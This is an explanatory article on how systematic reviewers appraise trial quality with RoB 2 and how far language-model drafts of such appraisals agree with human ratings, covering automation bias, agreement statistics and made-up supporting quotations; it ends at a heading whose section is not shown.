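# Automation bias and reliance on AI appraisals of study quality in systematic reviews and health guidelines

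## What is study appraisal, and what does it mean to rely on an AI for it?

In a systematic review, a team of researchers tries to find every study that bears on one question, such as whether a drug prevents migraine attacks, and works out what those studies jointly show. *Starting a review* (Lasserson, Thomas and Higgins, 2024) describes the method used by Cochrane, an international organisation that publishes reviews of health research. The team first writes a protocol, a plan that fixes the question, the kinds of study that will count and the methods of analysis, as far as possible before the findings can influence those choices. The researchers then search databases, discard studies that do not qualify, extract data from the rest, judge how far they can trust each study, combine the results and draw conclusions. Cochrane's training slides, *Assessing risk of bias in included studies*,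 list judging the studies as the seventh of ten steps, after data collection and before analysis. Health guideline panels use systematic reviews when deciding what to recommend.

The seventh step is appraisal, which is needed because pooling studies reduces only random error. A small trial can miss the truth by luck, and averaging many trials evens this out. But averaging doesn't correct flaws that push results in one direction, such as doctors steering healthier patients towards the new drug. Reviewers call the chance that results are skewed in this way the risk of bias.

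### From signalling questions to a rating

Cochrane's current tool for randomised trials, in which chance decides who gets which treatment, is RoB 2. Assessors use it to rate one result at a time, so a single trial can receive different ratings. In Cochrane's example, the count of deaths at the end of treatment may be at low risk of bias while the count two years later is at high risk. Each rating covers five domains.

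| Domain | What the assessor wants to find out |
|---|---|
| 1. Randomisation process | Did chance assign the treatments, and could recruiting staff foresee the next assignment? |
| 2. Deviations from intended interventions | Did taking part in the trial change the care people gave or sought, and did the analysis keep participants in their assigned groups? |
| 3. Missing outcome data | Did participants drop out of the results for reasons connected with how they fared? |
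| 4. Measurement of the outcome | Was the measure suitable, and could knowing the treatment have coloured the measurement? |
| 5. Selection of the reported result | Did the researchers pick this figure from several because of what it showed? |

Within each domain, the assessor answers a few signalling questions, which are meant to be reasonably factual. Chintalapati, Lai and colleagues (2025) count 22 across all domains in *ROBOTO2*, a paper on appraisal software. The possible answers are "yes", "probably yes", "probably no", "no" and "no information". "Yes" and "probably yes" have the same effect on the rating, but "yes" implies firm evidence and "probably yes" implies a judgement. A flowchart turns the answers into a proposed rating for the domain: low risk, some concerns or high risk.

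A result's overall rating is at least as bad as its worst domain rating, and "some concerns" in several domains can add up to high risk. Higgins, Savović and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing risk of bias in a randomized trial*, stress that the flowchart's rating is only a proposal, which assessors should check and may override if they write down why.

Here is an invented trial report to try the first domain on: "We randomised 120 adults with migraine to drug A or placebo. The groups had similar ages and attack rates at baseline." The report includes no other detail about how people were assigned.

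Question 1.1 in *Revised Cochrane risk-of-bias tool for randomized trials (RoB 2)* (Higgins, Savović and colleagues, 2019) is whether the allocation sequence was random. The word "randomised" doesn't settle this, because many trial authors have used it for non-random schemes such as alternation or odd and even birth dates. The tool therefore instructs assessors to answer "no information" when they have only the statement that the trial was randomised.

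Question 1.2 is whether the trial team concealed the sequence until each participant had enrolled. A doctor who knows that the next patient will get placebo can delay a patient she thinks needs the drug until a drug slot comes up, and the two groups then stop being comparable even though the list is random. A central telephone service prevents this, as do sequentially numbered, opaque, sealed envelopes if staff use them properly. The migraine report doesn't mention concealment, so the answer is again "no information".

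Question 1.3 is whether baseline differences between the groups suggest that something went wrong. Nothing in the report suggests this, so the answer is "no". The flowchart then gives "some concerns". Changing a few details in the report shows which answer determines this result.

| Change to the migraine report | 1.1 Random? | 1.2 Concealed? | 1.3 Suspicious imbalance? | Proposed rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
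| None | No information | No information | No | Some concerns |
| A central telephone service made the assignments | No information | Yes | No | Low risk |
| The groups held 82 and 38 people, with equal groups planned | No information | No information | Yes | High risk |
| The list hung on the clinic wall | No information | No | No | High risk |

If the other four domains were rated low risk, the unaltered report would get "some concerns" overall because one sentence is missing.

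The procedure still leaves room for judgement. Higgins and colleagues accept "probably yes" on concealment for a large trial run by an experienced trials unit, even where the report lacks the details. Two assessors may disagree about whether a given trial fits that description, so that one rates it low risk and the other "some concerns", without either having overlooked anything.

RoB 2 covers randomised trials only. ROBINS-I is for appraising non-randomised studies of interventions, in which something other than chance determined who received which intervention. AMSTAR 2 is for appraising systematic reviews. GRADE is for rating the certainty of a body of evidence, and one part of it uses the risk-of-bias ratings of the individual trials.

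### Why two people appraise each study

Cochrane requires at least two people to apply the tool to each study independently, and the team must decide in advance how to resolve disagreements. The stated reasons are to reduce mistakes and limit the influence of any one person's biases. Usually the two compare answers, recheck the report where they differ, and either agree on a rating or call in a third person.

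A hypothetical example shows why it matters that two assessors work independently. Suppose each, working alone, overlooks one flaw in five. If their lapses are unrelated, both overlook the same flaw only one time in 25. But if both start from the same draft and the draft has missed the flaw, their lapses become linked, and the joint rate can rise towards one in five.

Assessors often disagree. When two of the annotators working with Chintalapati and colleagues separately answered the signalling questions for 20 trials, their Cohen's kappa was 0.40. (Kappa measures agreement beyond chance; 0 is chance level and 1 is perfect.) Both had software assistance, but the figure is in line with earlier work on experienced raters. The two then held a consensus meeting and went back to the official guidance to find where they had diverged. According to the same paper, a trained reviewer needs 30 minutes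 or more per trial report for a RoB 2 assessment, and a large review can include hundreds of trials, each of which needs two assessors. A machine-written first draft is attractive because this work is so slow.

### How software drafts an appraisal

The first widely available tool, RobotReviewer, is a classifier, a program that learns from labelled examples to sort new items into fixed categories. To build it, Marshall, Kuiper and Wallace (*RobotReviewer*, 2015) started with 12,808 trial reports and took their labels from existing Cochrane reviews. Where the Cochrane reviewers had quoted a sentence to support a rating, a program tried to find that sentence in the article, so the system could learn which text goes with which rating. The matching was imperfect because reviewers sometimes misquote and text extracted from PDFs can be garbled.

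*The methodological quality of 176,620 randomized controlled trials*, a survey that relied on RobotReviewer, describes the tool's output as a probability, where below 0.5 means low risk and above 0.5 means "high or unclear". The version that Soboczenski, Trikalinos and colleagues tested on reviewers in *Machine learning to help researchers evaluate biases in clinical trials* (2019) covered four domains of Cochrane's older tool: sequence generation, allocation concealment, blinding of participants and staff, and blinding of the people who assess outcomes. RobotReviewer also highlights the sentences in the article that most strongly support its classification, but it doesn't write an explanation. For the migraine report, it could at most rate concealment "high/unclear" and highlight a sentence or two.

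A language model needs no specific training on appraisals because it is a general text generator and the user supplies the task in a prompt. The ROBOTO2 software by Chintalapati and colleagues is one example for RoB 2. It splits the trial report into paragraphs and, for each signalling question, selects the three whose wording is closest to the question. It then combines these paragraphs with an instruction, the question and the official guidance on how to answer it to form the prompt. The guidance for question 1.1 includes the rule about reports that say only "randomised". The developers had to extend the official guidance to cover every possible answer because they found that models may favour the options it mentions. The model returns one of the five answers and a written rationale. Ordinary code, rather than a language model, then runs the flowchart and produces the rating. The reviewer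 can see all of this and change any part.

An error can arise in the second step, the search, before the model answers. For some of the questions, human annotators had marked a passage that contained the answer, and the search ranked that passage in its top three only 45.5% of the time. The annotators marked at most one passage per question, so another passage may sometimes also have answered the question. If the sentence about the telephone service is in a paragraph outside the top three, "no information" is wrong about the trial, though reasonable given the passages in the prompt. The user sees the same answer on screen as for the migraine report, where it is correct.

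In February 2025, Rose, Bidonde and colleagues (2025), in *Using a Large Language Model (ChatGPT‐4o) to Assess the Risk of Bias*, pasted each trial's methods section into ChatGPT-4o and asked for a rating in each domain of the older Cochrane tool, without using signalling questions. The prompt also contained the rule for combining domains, so the model produced the overall rating instead of a flowchart. When they ran the same prompt a second time on each of 75 trials, the overall rating matched the first in 74.7% of cases, whereas a fixed classifier given the same file returns the same rating every time.

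Models have changed since these tests, and current ones can take in a whole article at once, so the paragraph search is no longer needed. They still take the study report and tool guidance as input and return a rating, reasons and often quotations. For the person checking, the main difference from RobotReviewer is the supporting text. RobotReviewer can highlight an irrelevant sentence, but it takes that sentence from the article. A language model generates its reasons and quotations, and nothing in that process guarantees that a quoted sentence exists. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) points out that errors are hard to detect because fabricated content is written in the same fluent, confident prose as accurate content.

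### What counts as relying on the draft

Ibrahim and colleagues treat over-reliance as a behaviour and trust as a state of mind. A reviewer may distrust the software and still accept its ratings to meet a deadline. In appraisal, over-reliance means accepting a wrong draft rating that the reviewer could have corrected. If trialists lied about their allocation envelopes and no document reveals it, accepting a "low risk" rating is an error, but neither the software nor the reviewer is to blame.

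Automation bias is the tendency to use automated cues as a "heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and ...". This standard definition comes from Mosier and colleagues and appears in *Michael is better than Mehmet*, a study of hiring software. The bias produces over-reliance and leads to two kinds of error.

A commission error is following wrong advice. Suppose a model answers "yes" on concealment for the migraine trial and cites a sentence stating that the placebo tablets looked identical to the drug. Identical tablets are evidence of blinding, which hides the treatment after assignment, but they do not show that anyone hid the assignment sequence beforehand. The reviewer accepts the answer, and the rating changes from "some concerns" to "low risk". A reviewer could plausibly miss this mistake, since Higgins and colleagues note that human review authors also confuse blinding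 and concealment.

An omission error occurs when a reviewer misses a problem because the system did not flag it. Suppose a third of the placebo group left the migraine trial early, and only a participant flow diagram shows this. The draft doesn't mention it, and the reviewer, who would have looked at the diagram if working from scratch, never does. *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, an experiment with software that warns prescribers of drug errors, counted commission errors, in which participants acted on a false alert, separately from omission errors, in which they missed an error that triggered no alert. An appraisal study could do the same, though omissions are harder to count because a wrong rating is visible in the appraisal, while someone has to know what the flow diagram shows to record that a reviewer missed it.

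Several neighbouring terms describe different things, and the loose use of "automation bias" for all of them causes confusion.

Anchoring occurs when a starting point influences a person's judgement even though they examine the evidence. For example, a reviewer sees "low risk" in the AI's draft, reads the whole report, finds serious problems and settles on "some concerns", when she would have chosen "high risk" without the draft. A colleague's first opinion could have had the same effect. Chintalapati and colleagues acknowledge that their annotators may have anchored on the model's output, and leave measuring this effect to future work.

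Complacency is a lapse in monitoring. For example, after 30 sound AI drafts, a reviewer who is also screening abstracts for another project might stop opening the PDF files and miss an error in the next draft. *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety* links complacency to systems that have generally been reliable, multitasking and the end of a shift. Complacency overlaps with automation bias, and *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review of the experiments, proposes a single model to explain both.

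Reliance on an AI's draft rating is justified when the reviewer has good reason to accept it. For example, a model drafts a rating of "low risk" and cites a sentence saying that a central pharmacy held the allocation list. The reviewer finds that sentence in the study report and accepts the rating. If she had accepted it without checking, the review would contain the same rating, so counting accepted drafts can't show whether her reliance was justified.

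Under-reliance means rejecting an AI draft that is correct. For example, a model's draft cites a description of central allocation in a supplementary file. The reviewer found an invented quotation in the model's output last week, so she does not open the file and leaves allocation concealment at "no information". The trial ends up with a worse rating than it deserves.

### Correct ratings with unsupported reasons

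An AI appraisal is an unsupported judgement if the reasons it gives are not in the study report or do not justify the rating. Cochrane already requires reviewers to justify every risk-of-bias judgement and give a source, such as a quotation or a letter from the trial's investigators, so that readers and editors can see where the support came from.

A judgement can fail this test and still carry the right rating. Suppose the model rates the migraine trial at low risk in the first domain because "allocation used sequentially numbered, opaque, sealed envelopes", but the report contains no such sentence. The trial's registry entry, which the model never received, records that a central telephone service made the assignments. The low-risk rating is therefore correct, but the quotation supporting it is made up. A test that compares only ratings with a human consensus would count this as a success.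 If a telephone service did run the allocation, the rating based on the identical tablets is also right by luck, because the sentence it cites is real but has no bearing on concealment.

There is some evidence that reviewers treat ratings and their supporting text separately. Soboczenski and colleagues gave 41 volunteers RobotReviewer's suggestions on two trial reports each, 328 domain ratings in total. The volunteers left 301 of the ratings unchanged (91%), but only 202 of the sets of highlighted text (62%), so in at least 99 cases someone kept the rating but changed its supporting text. Most changes to the text were partial, and some may have only trimmed it, so 99 is not a count of unsupported judgements. In 13 cases the volunteer replaced all the highlighted text with other passages.

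Those volunteers had the article open beside the suggestions, with the highlights marked in the text. Checking a language model's draft takes an extra step, because the reviewer must first search the report to confirm that it contains the quoted words. The sentence about sealed envelopes is well formed, relevant and sufficient for the rating, so even a close reading of the explanation would not reveal that the sentence is missing from the report.

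## How accurate are language models at judging study quality?

On the usual three-level RoB 2 scale, language models have matched human reviewers' overall ratings for between 36% and 70% of trials, depending on the model, the trials and the reviewers used for comparison. People who apply RoB 2 to the same trials also often disagree with each other, so a mismatch is not always the model's mistake.

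*Exploring the potential of Claude 2 for risk of bias assessment* (Eisele-Metzger, Lieberum and colleagues, 2025) summarises the earliest results, which conflicted. In one test, GPT-4 applied RoB 2 to 157 trials from 34 Cochrane reviews, and its overall ratings agreed with the Cochrane authors' only slightly better than chance (a kappa of 0.16). In the other, from 2024, Honghao Lai and colleagues had ChatGPT and Claude rate 30 trials. Agreement ranged from middling to very good across domains, with kappas of 0.54 to 0.96 for ChatGPT and 0.76 to 0.96 for Claude. But this test used a modified version of Cochrane's older tool with only two possible answers, low or high risk, and no overall rating, and the 30 trials came from only three reviews.

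### The tests from 2024 to 2026

Most later tests used RoB 2 itself, but they differed in what the model was given to read. Eisele-Metzger and colleagues gave Claude 2 the article and a machine-made summary of the trial's protocol or registry entry, if there was one. In *Large language models for risk-of-bias assessment in randomised clinical trials*, Nyrhi, Ponkilainen and colleagues (2026) gave four chatbots the article and any protocol they could obtain. In *Evaluating large language model performance in Risk of Bias assessments*, Gandhi, Shokravi and colleagues (2026) uploaded the article to OpenAI's o3 with web browsing switched on, so the model could in principle look up the trial's registration. In *Evaluating the Accuracy of Large Language Models in Risk-of-Bias Assessment*, Lai, Lin and Liu (2026), a different team from the 2024 one, uploaded the full article. In *Large Language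 Model–Assisted Risk-of-Bias Assessment in Randomized Controlled Trials* (Huang, Lai and colleagues, 2025), the three human reviewers who set the reference ratings also ignored protocols and appendices, so that they and the model worked from the same text.

Other teams used different tools. Rose and colleagues, described earlier, used the older Cochrane tool. *Assessing the risk of bias of clinical trials with large language models* (Vidor, Casiraghi and colleagues, 2026) used ROBUST-RCT, a 2025 tool designed to be simpler than RoB 2. *Analysis of Item‐Level Disagreement Between Researchers and ChatGPT on the PEDro Scale* (Valera‐Calero, Monclús‐Díez and colleagues, 2026) used the PEDro scale, a yes-or-no checklist popular in physiotherapy. *Large Language Model Risk of Bias Assessment for Studies in Environmental Health* (Adam, Agai and colleagues, 2026) applied the Navigation Guide, whose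 four main ratings are low, probably low, probably high and high, to observational studies of PFAS, a group of industrial chemicals. In its main test, the model only had to judge relevant passages that human reviewers had already picked out.

| Test | Model and date | Studies and tool | Reference ratings | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eisele-Metzger and colleagues | Claude 2, February 2024 | 100 trials, RoB 2 | Cochrane reviews | 41% overall, kappa 0.22 |
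| Huang and colleagues | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 2024 | 40 trials, RoB 2 | Consensus of three reviewers | 65% overall for one half of the trials, 70% for the other |
| Lai and colleagues | o3-mini-high, early 2025 | 29 trials, RoB 2 reduced to two ratings | Cochrane reviews | 73% and 76% of domain ratings in two runs |
| Rose and colleagues | GPT-4o, February 2025 | 75 trials, older Cochrane tool | Cochrane reviews | 50.7% overall, kappa 0.215 |
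| Nyrhi and colleagues | o3, DeepSeek v3, Grok 3 and Gemini Flash 2.0, March–May 2025 | 100 trials with the older tool, 100 with RoB 2 | Published reviews | Kappa 0.27–0.39 (older tool), 0.06–0.13 (RoB 2) |
| Gandhi and colleagues | o3, April–May 2025 | 50 trials, RoB 2 | A blinded panel, and the original review authors | 46% overall with the panel, 36% with the authors |
| Vidor and colleagues | GPT-4-turbo, Gemini 2.5 Pro, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3, May 2025 | 9 trials, ROBUST-RCT | Consensus of three medical students | AC2 0.46–0.69 |
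| Valera‐Calero and colleagues | GPT-5, 2025 | 227 trials, PEDro scale | Ten published reviews | 83–95% on each item that counts towards the score |
| Adam and colleagues | GPT-5-mini, August 2025 version | 128 observational studies, Navigation Guide | Consensus of two reviewers | 64.5% of domain ratings, kappa 0.199, AC2 0.882 |

Every model in the table dates from 2025 or earlier. Adam and colleagues cite a 2026 comparison by Saadi and colleagues in which GPT-5.2 Instant, Gemini-3 Fast and Claude Opus 4.6 applied ROBINS-I. According to Adam and colleagues, that comparison and their own test both found, in broad terms, that the models performed too poorly to be used without human oversight and that performance varied by domain.

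The table can't show whether models are improving, because the tools, trials and reference ratings differ between rows. The few direct comparisons have mixed results. When Eisele-Metzger and colleagues ran the same step-by-step prompt on Claude 2 and the newer Claude 3 Opus, raw agreement rose from 42% to 45%, but kappa fell from 0.28 to 0.19. Nyrhi and colleagues expected models that reason before answering to do better, but DeepSeek v3, which doesn't reason first, did at least as well on both tools as o3, which does.

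### Three ways to count agreement

Raw agreement, the share of ratings on which two raters match, can be high even when one rater has no skill. In the test by Lai and colleagues, the Cochrane authors had rated 114 of 145 domains low risk, so a program that always answered "low risk" would have scored 79%, higher than o3-mini-high scored in either run. In Rose and colleagues' sample, Cochrane authors had rated 53 of the 75 trials high risk, so a program that always answered "high risk" would have scored 71%, compared with GPT-4o's 51%.

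Cohen's kappa takes this into account. It starts from how often two raters would match if each kept the same mix of ratings but handed them out at random:

kappa = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

In the study by Rose and colleagues, the agreement expected by chance was 37.1%, so kappa is (0.507 − 0.371) / (1 − 0.371), or about 0.22. GPT-4o's agreement was therefore roughly a fifth of the way from chance to perfect. A program that always gives the same answer gets a kappa of zero. Weighted kappa gives partial credit for near misses, such as when one rater chooses "some concerns" and the other chooses "high risk".

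Kappa can be low despite high raw agreement when almost all the studies belong in one category. Suppose two reviewers each rate 90 of 100 studies low risk and 10 high risk. They agree on 82 of the low ratings and 2 of the high ones, so their raw agreement is 84%. The agreement expected by chance is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82, so kappa is 0.11.

Gwet's coefficients use an estimate of chance agreement that shrinks as more ratings fall into a single category. With two categories, the estimate in this example is 2 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.18, and the coefficient is (0.84 − 0.18) / (1 − 0.18) = 0.80. The same 84% agreement can therefore correctly produce a coefficient of 0.11 or 0.80, depending on how chance agreement is estimated. AC2 is the version of Gwet's coefficient that also gives credit for ratings that nearly match.

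In Adam and colleagues' study, the human consensus was "low" for 924 of 1,007 ratings, "probably low" for 58, "probably high" for 25 and "high" for none. GPT-5-mini matched it exactly 64.5% of the time. On the study's verbal scale, the model's kappa of 0.199 is "poor" but its AC2 of 0.882 is "almost perfect". The AC2 is so high because nearly all the ratings were at the low end and most of the model's misses were one step off.

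The same team ran Gemini-3 as a check. It matched the consensus exactly only 50.7% of the time, but its AC2 was slightly higher, at 0.891, because its errors more often fell on the same side of the scale as the consensus. A program that always answered "low" would have matched 92% of the ratings and had an AC2 above 0.95, but a kappa of zero.

None of these summary numbers measures how the model did on the studies that had a problem, which are the 25 rated "probably high". GPT-5-mini put 10 of those on the low side. The sample is small, but a reviewer would probably learn more from this result than from any of the three coefficients.

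The two human reviewers in that study agreed exactly on 81.2% of ratings, but their kappa was only 0.138. A low kappa is therefore weak evidence that a rater, human or machine, is unreliable when most of the studies fall into the same rating category.

Comparisons across papers can easily go wrong for the same reason. Vidor and colleagues report AC2 for their models but Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for more than two raters, for their medical students (0.49), so the models' higher numbers don't mean that they agreed better than the students did. Rose and colleagues write that earlier studies found human agreement of 16% to 81%, but the 16% appears to be a kappa of 0.16 misread as a percentage. They then use the 16% to calculate how much work an AI second reviewer could save, which makes using only human reviewers look worse than it is.

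Researchers can also interpret similar results differently. Eisele-Metzger and colleagues found a kappa of 0.22 and advised against using Claude for RoB 2. Rose and colleagues found a kappa of 0.215 and concluded that such systems may help streamline reviews. The two papers do not really contradict each other, since the first is about replacing reviewers and the second is about assisting them, but someone who read only the abstracts could easily think that one model had failed and the other had passed.

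### Why the results differ

How accurately models judge study quality seems to depend heavily on the appraisal tool. Nyrhi and colleagues tested the same four models on two tools in the same weeks, and all four agreed better with human ratings on the older Cochrane tool than on RoB 2. The trials differed between the two tools, which may explain some of the gap. Still, human reviewers also find RoB 2 harder to apply consistently.

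Accuracy varies partly because some items are harder to judge than others. On the PEDro scale, GPT-5 matched the published reviews on about 94% of trials for random allocation and 95% for blinding of therapists. Agreement was lower for adequate follow-up (83%) and for whether the groups were similar at the start (86%). In Rose and colleagues' test, GPT-4o matched Cochrane authors on 78.7% of trials for the randomisation process but only 50.7% for the overall rating. An error in any domain can affect the overall rating, because one wrong "high risk" is enough to change it.

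The evidence suggests that models fail more often because they interpret a passage differently than because they can't find it. Lai and colleagues compared the model's stated reasons with the Cochrane authors' evidence for 74 mismatched ratings. In 55 of them, the model had picked up the same key points but drawn a different conclusion. In the other 19, the model and the Cochrane authors had taken different facts from the article.

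Adam and colleagues supplied the passages so that GPT-5-mini didn't have to search for them, and it matched only 64.5% of ratings. Exact agreement rose to 74.4% when the model chose its own passages from the full article. At least for that set of studies, the model found judging the text harder than finding it.

A domain that sounds factual can still call for inference. Randomisation was the worst domain for o3-mini-high, at 62%. Lai and colleagues noticed that its explanations leaned on keywords: where the report lacked the words "allocation concealment", the model tended to answer "some concerns", although human reviewers had inferred low risk from a phrase such as "centralized randomization". (A central service conceals the sequence, as in the migraine example.)

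Missing documents explain some of the errors in domain 5 (selection of the reported result), which an assessor can hardly judge without the trial's protocol or registration. None of the four chatbots tested by Nyrhi and colleagues retrieved public protocols, even when the prompt told them to and they had correctly identified the registration number. The team then recalculated the overall ratings, using the human rating for domain 5 wherever the protocol had been unavailable. Agreement on the overall rating didn't improve for o3 (kappa 0.05) and rose from 0.12 to 0.19 for DeepSeek v3, so most of the disagreement had other causes.

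The wording of the prompt can push ratings in one direction. Gandhi and colleagues told o3 to judge strictly by what the article reported and not to extrapolate. They suspect that this made the model less likely to look up trial registrations, even though browsing was on, and led it to mark trials down for incomplete reporting. The choice of prompt mattered less when Eisele-Metzger and colleagues tried three with Claude 2. Raw agreement on the overall rating stayed between 41% and 47%, and the shortest prompt had the highest raw agreement but not the highest kappa.

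#### Could the models have seen the answers?

Cochrane reviews are public, so a model may have been trained on the published ratings, in which case its agreement with them would partly reflect memorisation. Eisele-Metzger and colleagues tried to prevent this by leaving the name "RoB 2" out of their main prompt and describing the procedure instead. Rose and colleagues suggest memorisation as one possible reason for the good results on randomisation, since Cochrane reviews report that domain clearly, whereas an overall rating is not a standard part of the older tool.

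A model that repeats published ratings from memory should agree better with those than with fresh ratings made for the study. Two of the tests compared a model with both, and in each the model agreed better with the fresh ratings. In the half of Huang and colleagues' trials with more varied ratings, Claude 3.5 Sonnet matched the team's own reviewers 65% of the time and the published Cochrane ratings 57.5% of the time. In Gandhi and colleagues' test, o3 matched the new panel on 46% of trials and the published ratings on 36%. This is a rough comparison and doesn't rule out memory, particularly as Huang and colleagues' reviewers used only the text the model saw, but it suggests that recall was not driving the results.

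#### Does asking twice help?

Other models besides GPT-4o also change their ratings between runs of the same prompt. GPT-5-mini gave the same rating in all five runs for 62% of Adam and colleagues' items, but for only 32% of those in the selection bias domain. Three runs of Claude 2 agreed for 68 of 100 trials. Two runs of Claude 3.5 Sonnet matched on 85% of items, and two runs of o3-mini-high matched on 89%.

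If a reviewer reruns a prompt and gets the same rating, this shows some consistency in the model but is little evidence that the rating is correct. In Lai and colleagues' test, the two runs agreed best on randomisation (kappa 0.86), but both were least accurate in that domain. Taking the majority vote of five runs also did not improve GPT-5-mini's accuracy.

### Which way do the errors lean?

A draft appraisal that is too strict wastes the reviewer's time and may lead to a trial being marked down unfairly, while one that is too lenient gives the reviewer no warning that there is a problem to look for.

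GPT-5 was slightly stricter than human reviewers on the PEDro scale, based on the item counts in Valera‐Calero and colleagues' study. Its mean score works out at 5.58 on the ten of the scale's 11 items that count towards the score, against 5.66 in the published reviews. Valera‐Calero and colleagues report a mean of 6.54 for GPT-5 and conclude that it was too favourable, but that figure includes the first item, on eligibility criteria, which doesn't count towards the score and isn't included in the reviews' mean.

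Other tests found clear leanings, some lenient and some strict. Eisele-Metzger and colleagues found 18 domain ratings where Claude 2 and the human reviewers gave opposite judgments, one low risk and the other high. Claude 2 gave the low-risk rating in 16 of them. GPT-4o was more lenient than the Cochrane authors in 30 of its 37 disagreements with them.

The later models were mostly stricter. In Gandhi and colleagues' test, o3 rated 34% of trials high risk, compared with 22% for the panel and 12% for the original review authors. Most of the models Nyrhi and colleagues tested rated most trials as having at least some concerns. Vidor and colleagues found DeepSeek-R1 stricter than their human consensus. GPT-5-mini was stricter than the reference in 32.6% of ratings and more lenient in 2.9%.

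The samples partly explain whether a model appeared strict or lenient. When the reference rating is "low" risk of bias, a model's rating can differ only by being stricter, and 92% of Adam and colleagues' reference ratings were "low". Most trials in Rose and colleagues' sample were at high risk, where a different rating can only be more lenient. A team that wants to know whether its own model tends to be strict or lenient would need to test it on studies at both low and high risk.

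The samples don't fully explain the difference, because the stated reasons differ too. Claude 2 often assumed that a trial had concealed its allocation properly when the Cochrane reviewers had objected that the report didn't say so. GPT-5-mini instead treated missing information as a fault, and missing information accounted for about 40% of its conflicts with the human raters. In the selective reporting domain, it marked down 52 studies by one step because they had no explicit protocol.

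There are too few models, and their prompts differ too much, to tell whether older models rated studies leniently when information was missing and newer ones rate them harshly. Gemini Flash 2.0 doesn't fit that pattern. In Nyrhi and colleagues' test, it rated as high risk only 5% of the trials that human reviewers had rated high risk on RoB 2.

A strict model can still miss high-risk trials. o3 rated 17 of Gandhi and colleagues' 50 trials high risk, but those 17 included only 5 of the 11 that the panel had rated high risk. The panel had rated the other 12 less severely. A reviewer would therefore be wrong to trust a model's low ratings just because it is strict overall.

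### How much do human reviewers disagree?

All these figures treat some set of human ratings as correct, but human raters can disagree widely with each other. Eisele-Metzger and colleagues describe two experiments by Minozzi and colleagues that show this. In the first, four people independently applied RoB 2 to 70 trials on unrelated topics, and their kappa for the overall rating was 0.16, no better than GPT-4's agreement with Cochrane authors. In the second, four raters assessed trials on a similar topic. Their kappa was initially −0.15, which is worse than chance, but rose to 0.42 after they wrote instructions for applying the tool to that topic, so much of the disagreement came from choices that the official guidance leaves open.

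Huang and colleagues encountered one such choice, which arises when patients report their own pain and know which treatment they got, but the staff who assess outcomes don't. Some Cochrane authors saw no problem because the assessors were blinded, while Huang and colleagues' reviewers saw one because the patient is in effect the assessor. Largely because of this difference, the two groups agreed on only 67.5% of ratings in the domain on outcome measurement. Whichever interpretation a model follows, its rating will count as wrong to the experts who chose the other.

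The fairest way to judge a model is to compare it with how well people agree on the same studies. In Gandhi and colleagues' test, the panel agreed with the original review authors on 54% of overall ratings and with o3 on 46%, a difference of four trials out of 50. The gap was wider in Adam and colleagues' study. Each human reviewer matched the consensus on at least 87.5% of ratings, but that figure is inflated because the reviewers had helped to make the consensus. Their agreement with each other, 81.2%, is the better comparison for GPT-5-mini's 64.5%.

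Published ratings may also be biased in one direction. Gandhi and colleagues' panel had not seen the review authors' ratings and was clearly stricter than the review authors. The difference between o3 and the panel was smaller and could have been due to chance. Compared only with the published ratings, o3 would have seemed far too harsh, but part of the explanation may be that the review authors were generous.

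Three teams re-examined disagreements between models and human reviewers to judge who had been right. Eisele-Metzger and colleagues reread the reports behind the 18 cases where Claude 2 and the Cochrane authors gave opposite ratings. They sided with the Cochrane authors in 6 and with Claude 2 in none. In the other 12, they would have chosen "some concerns", a rating neither side had given. An expert working with Adam and colleagues reviewed the 85 ratings where GPT-5-mini and the human consensus were on opposite sides of the scale. She sided with the humans in 40 and with the model in 26, and chose something in between for 19. Valera‐Calero and colleagues judged GPT-5 to be right in 92 of 230 disagreements on the scored items.

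The newer models did better in these comparisons, though the tools and the kinds of disagreement differed. Adam and colleagues' expert also knew which rating came from the model, which could have biased her for or against it. Even so, for the two GPT-5 models, the model had the better answer in between 30% and 40% of the apparent errors.

Reference ratings can also contain clerical errors. Lai and colleagues found what they took to be a typing error in a Cochrane review's ratings for one trial. In one of their two runs, o3-mini-high's rating for domain 2 happened to match the apparent error, so correcting it lowered the model's measured accuracy.

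### Do the reasons support the ratings?

Accuracy tests mostly score a model's ratings, not the reasons it gives for them. Scoring the reasons requires knowing which sentences in a paper justify each judgement. RoBBR, a benchmark that Jianyou Wang and colleagues built from more than 500 biomedical papers, matches expert reviewers' risk-of-bias judgements to individual sentences. Researchers can use it to score whether a model finds the right evidence separately from whether it gives the right rating.

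The tests in the table give examples of unsupported reasons but don't show how often they occurred. None reports how many of a model's quotations were missing from the trial report. Eisele-Metzger and colleagues mention that Claude 2 sometimes put wrong information in its supporting text, such as a percentage of missing data that differed from the Cochrane authors' figure, or a claim that outcome assessors were blinded when the authors stated that the assessors knew which treatment each participant had received. The team checked the original reports only when the two ratings directly contradicted each other, so nobody looked for bad reasons behind ratings that matched.

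A genuine quotation can accompany a wrong answer, as with the identical tablets. Claude 3.5 Sonnet correctly extracted a sentence saying that an independent psychologist had generated the randomisation list with Excel's random-number function, but answered "no information" when asked whether the sequence was random. A reviewer who checked only that the quotation was real would have missed this error. In other trials, the model misread how many people had been randomised and how many had finished, miscalculated the share of missing data, and carried the mistake into later questions.

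A model can also fail at the last step, going from reasons to a rating. Adam and colleagues report that their reviewers sometimes couldn't see how GPT-5-mini's justification led to its rating. They warn that such justifications are generated text and may not reflect how the model reached its answer.

Huang and colleagues had Claude 3.5 Sonnet answer the signalling questions and also give its own domain ratings. It answered 83.2% of the questions correctly, but its ratings did not always follow from its answers and tended towards "some concerns". The team then set aside the model's ratings and used a spreadsheet to apply the official RoB 2 flowchart to its answers. Accuracy improved most in domain 2, rising from 55% to 95% in the version for reviewers who want to know the effect of following a treatment.

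That jump is less impressive than it looks, because the reviewers had rated 19 of those 20 trials high risk, so answering "high risk" every time would also have scored 95%. In the more common version of domain 2, about the effect of being assigned to a treatment, accuracy rose only from 65% to 67.5%. The contradictions may also depend on how the task is set up. Eisele-Metzger and colleagues asked Claude 2 about each domain separately, then gave it the five results and asked for an overall rating. Only 2 of its 100 overall ratings clearly broke the rule for combining domains. ROBOTO2 eliminates this kind of error by using ordinary code to apply the flowchart, but the code can't correct a wrong answer to a signalling question.

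## Do reviewers accept AI appraisals that they should correct?

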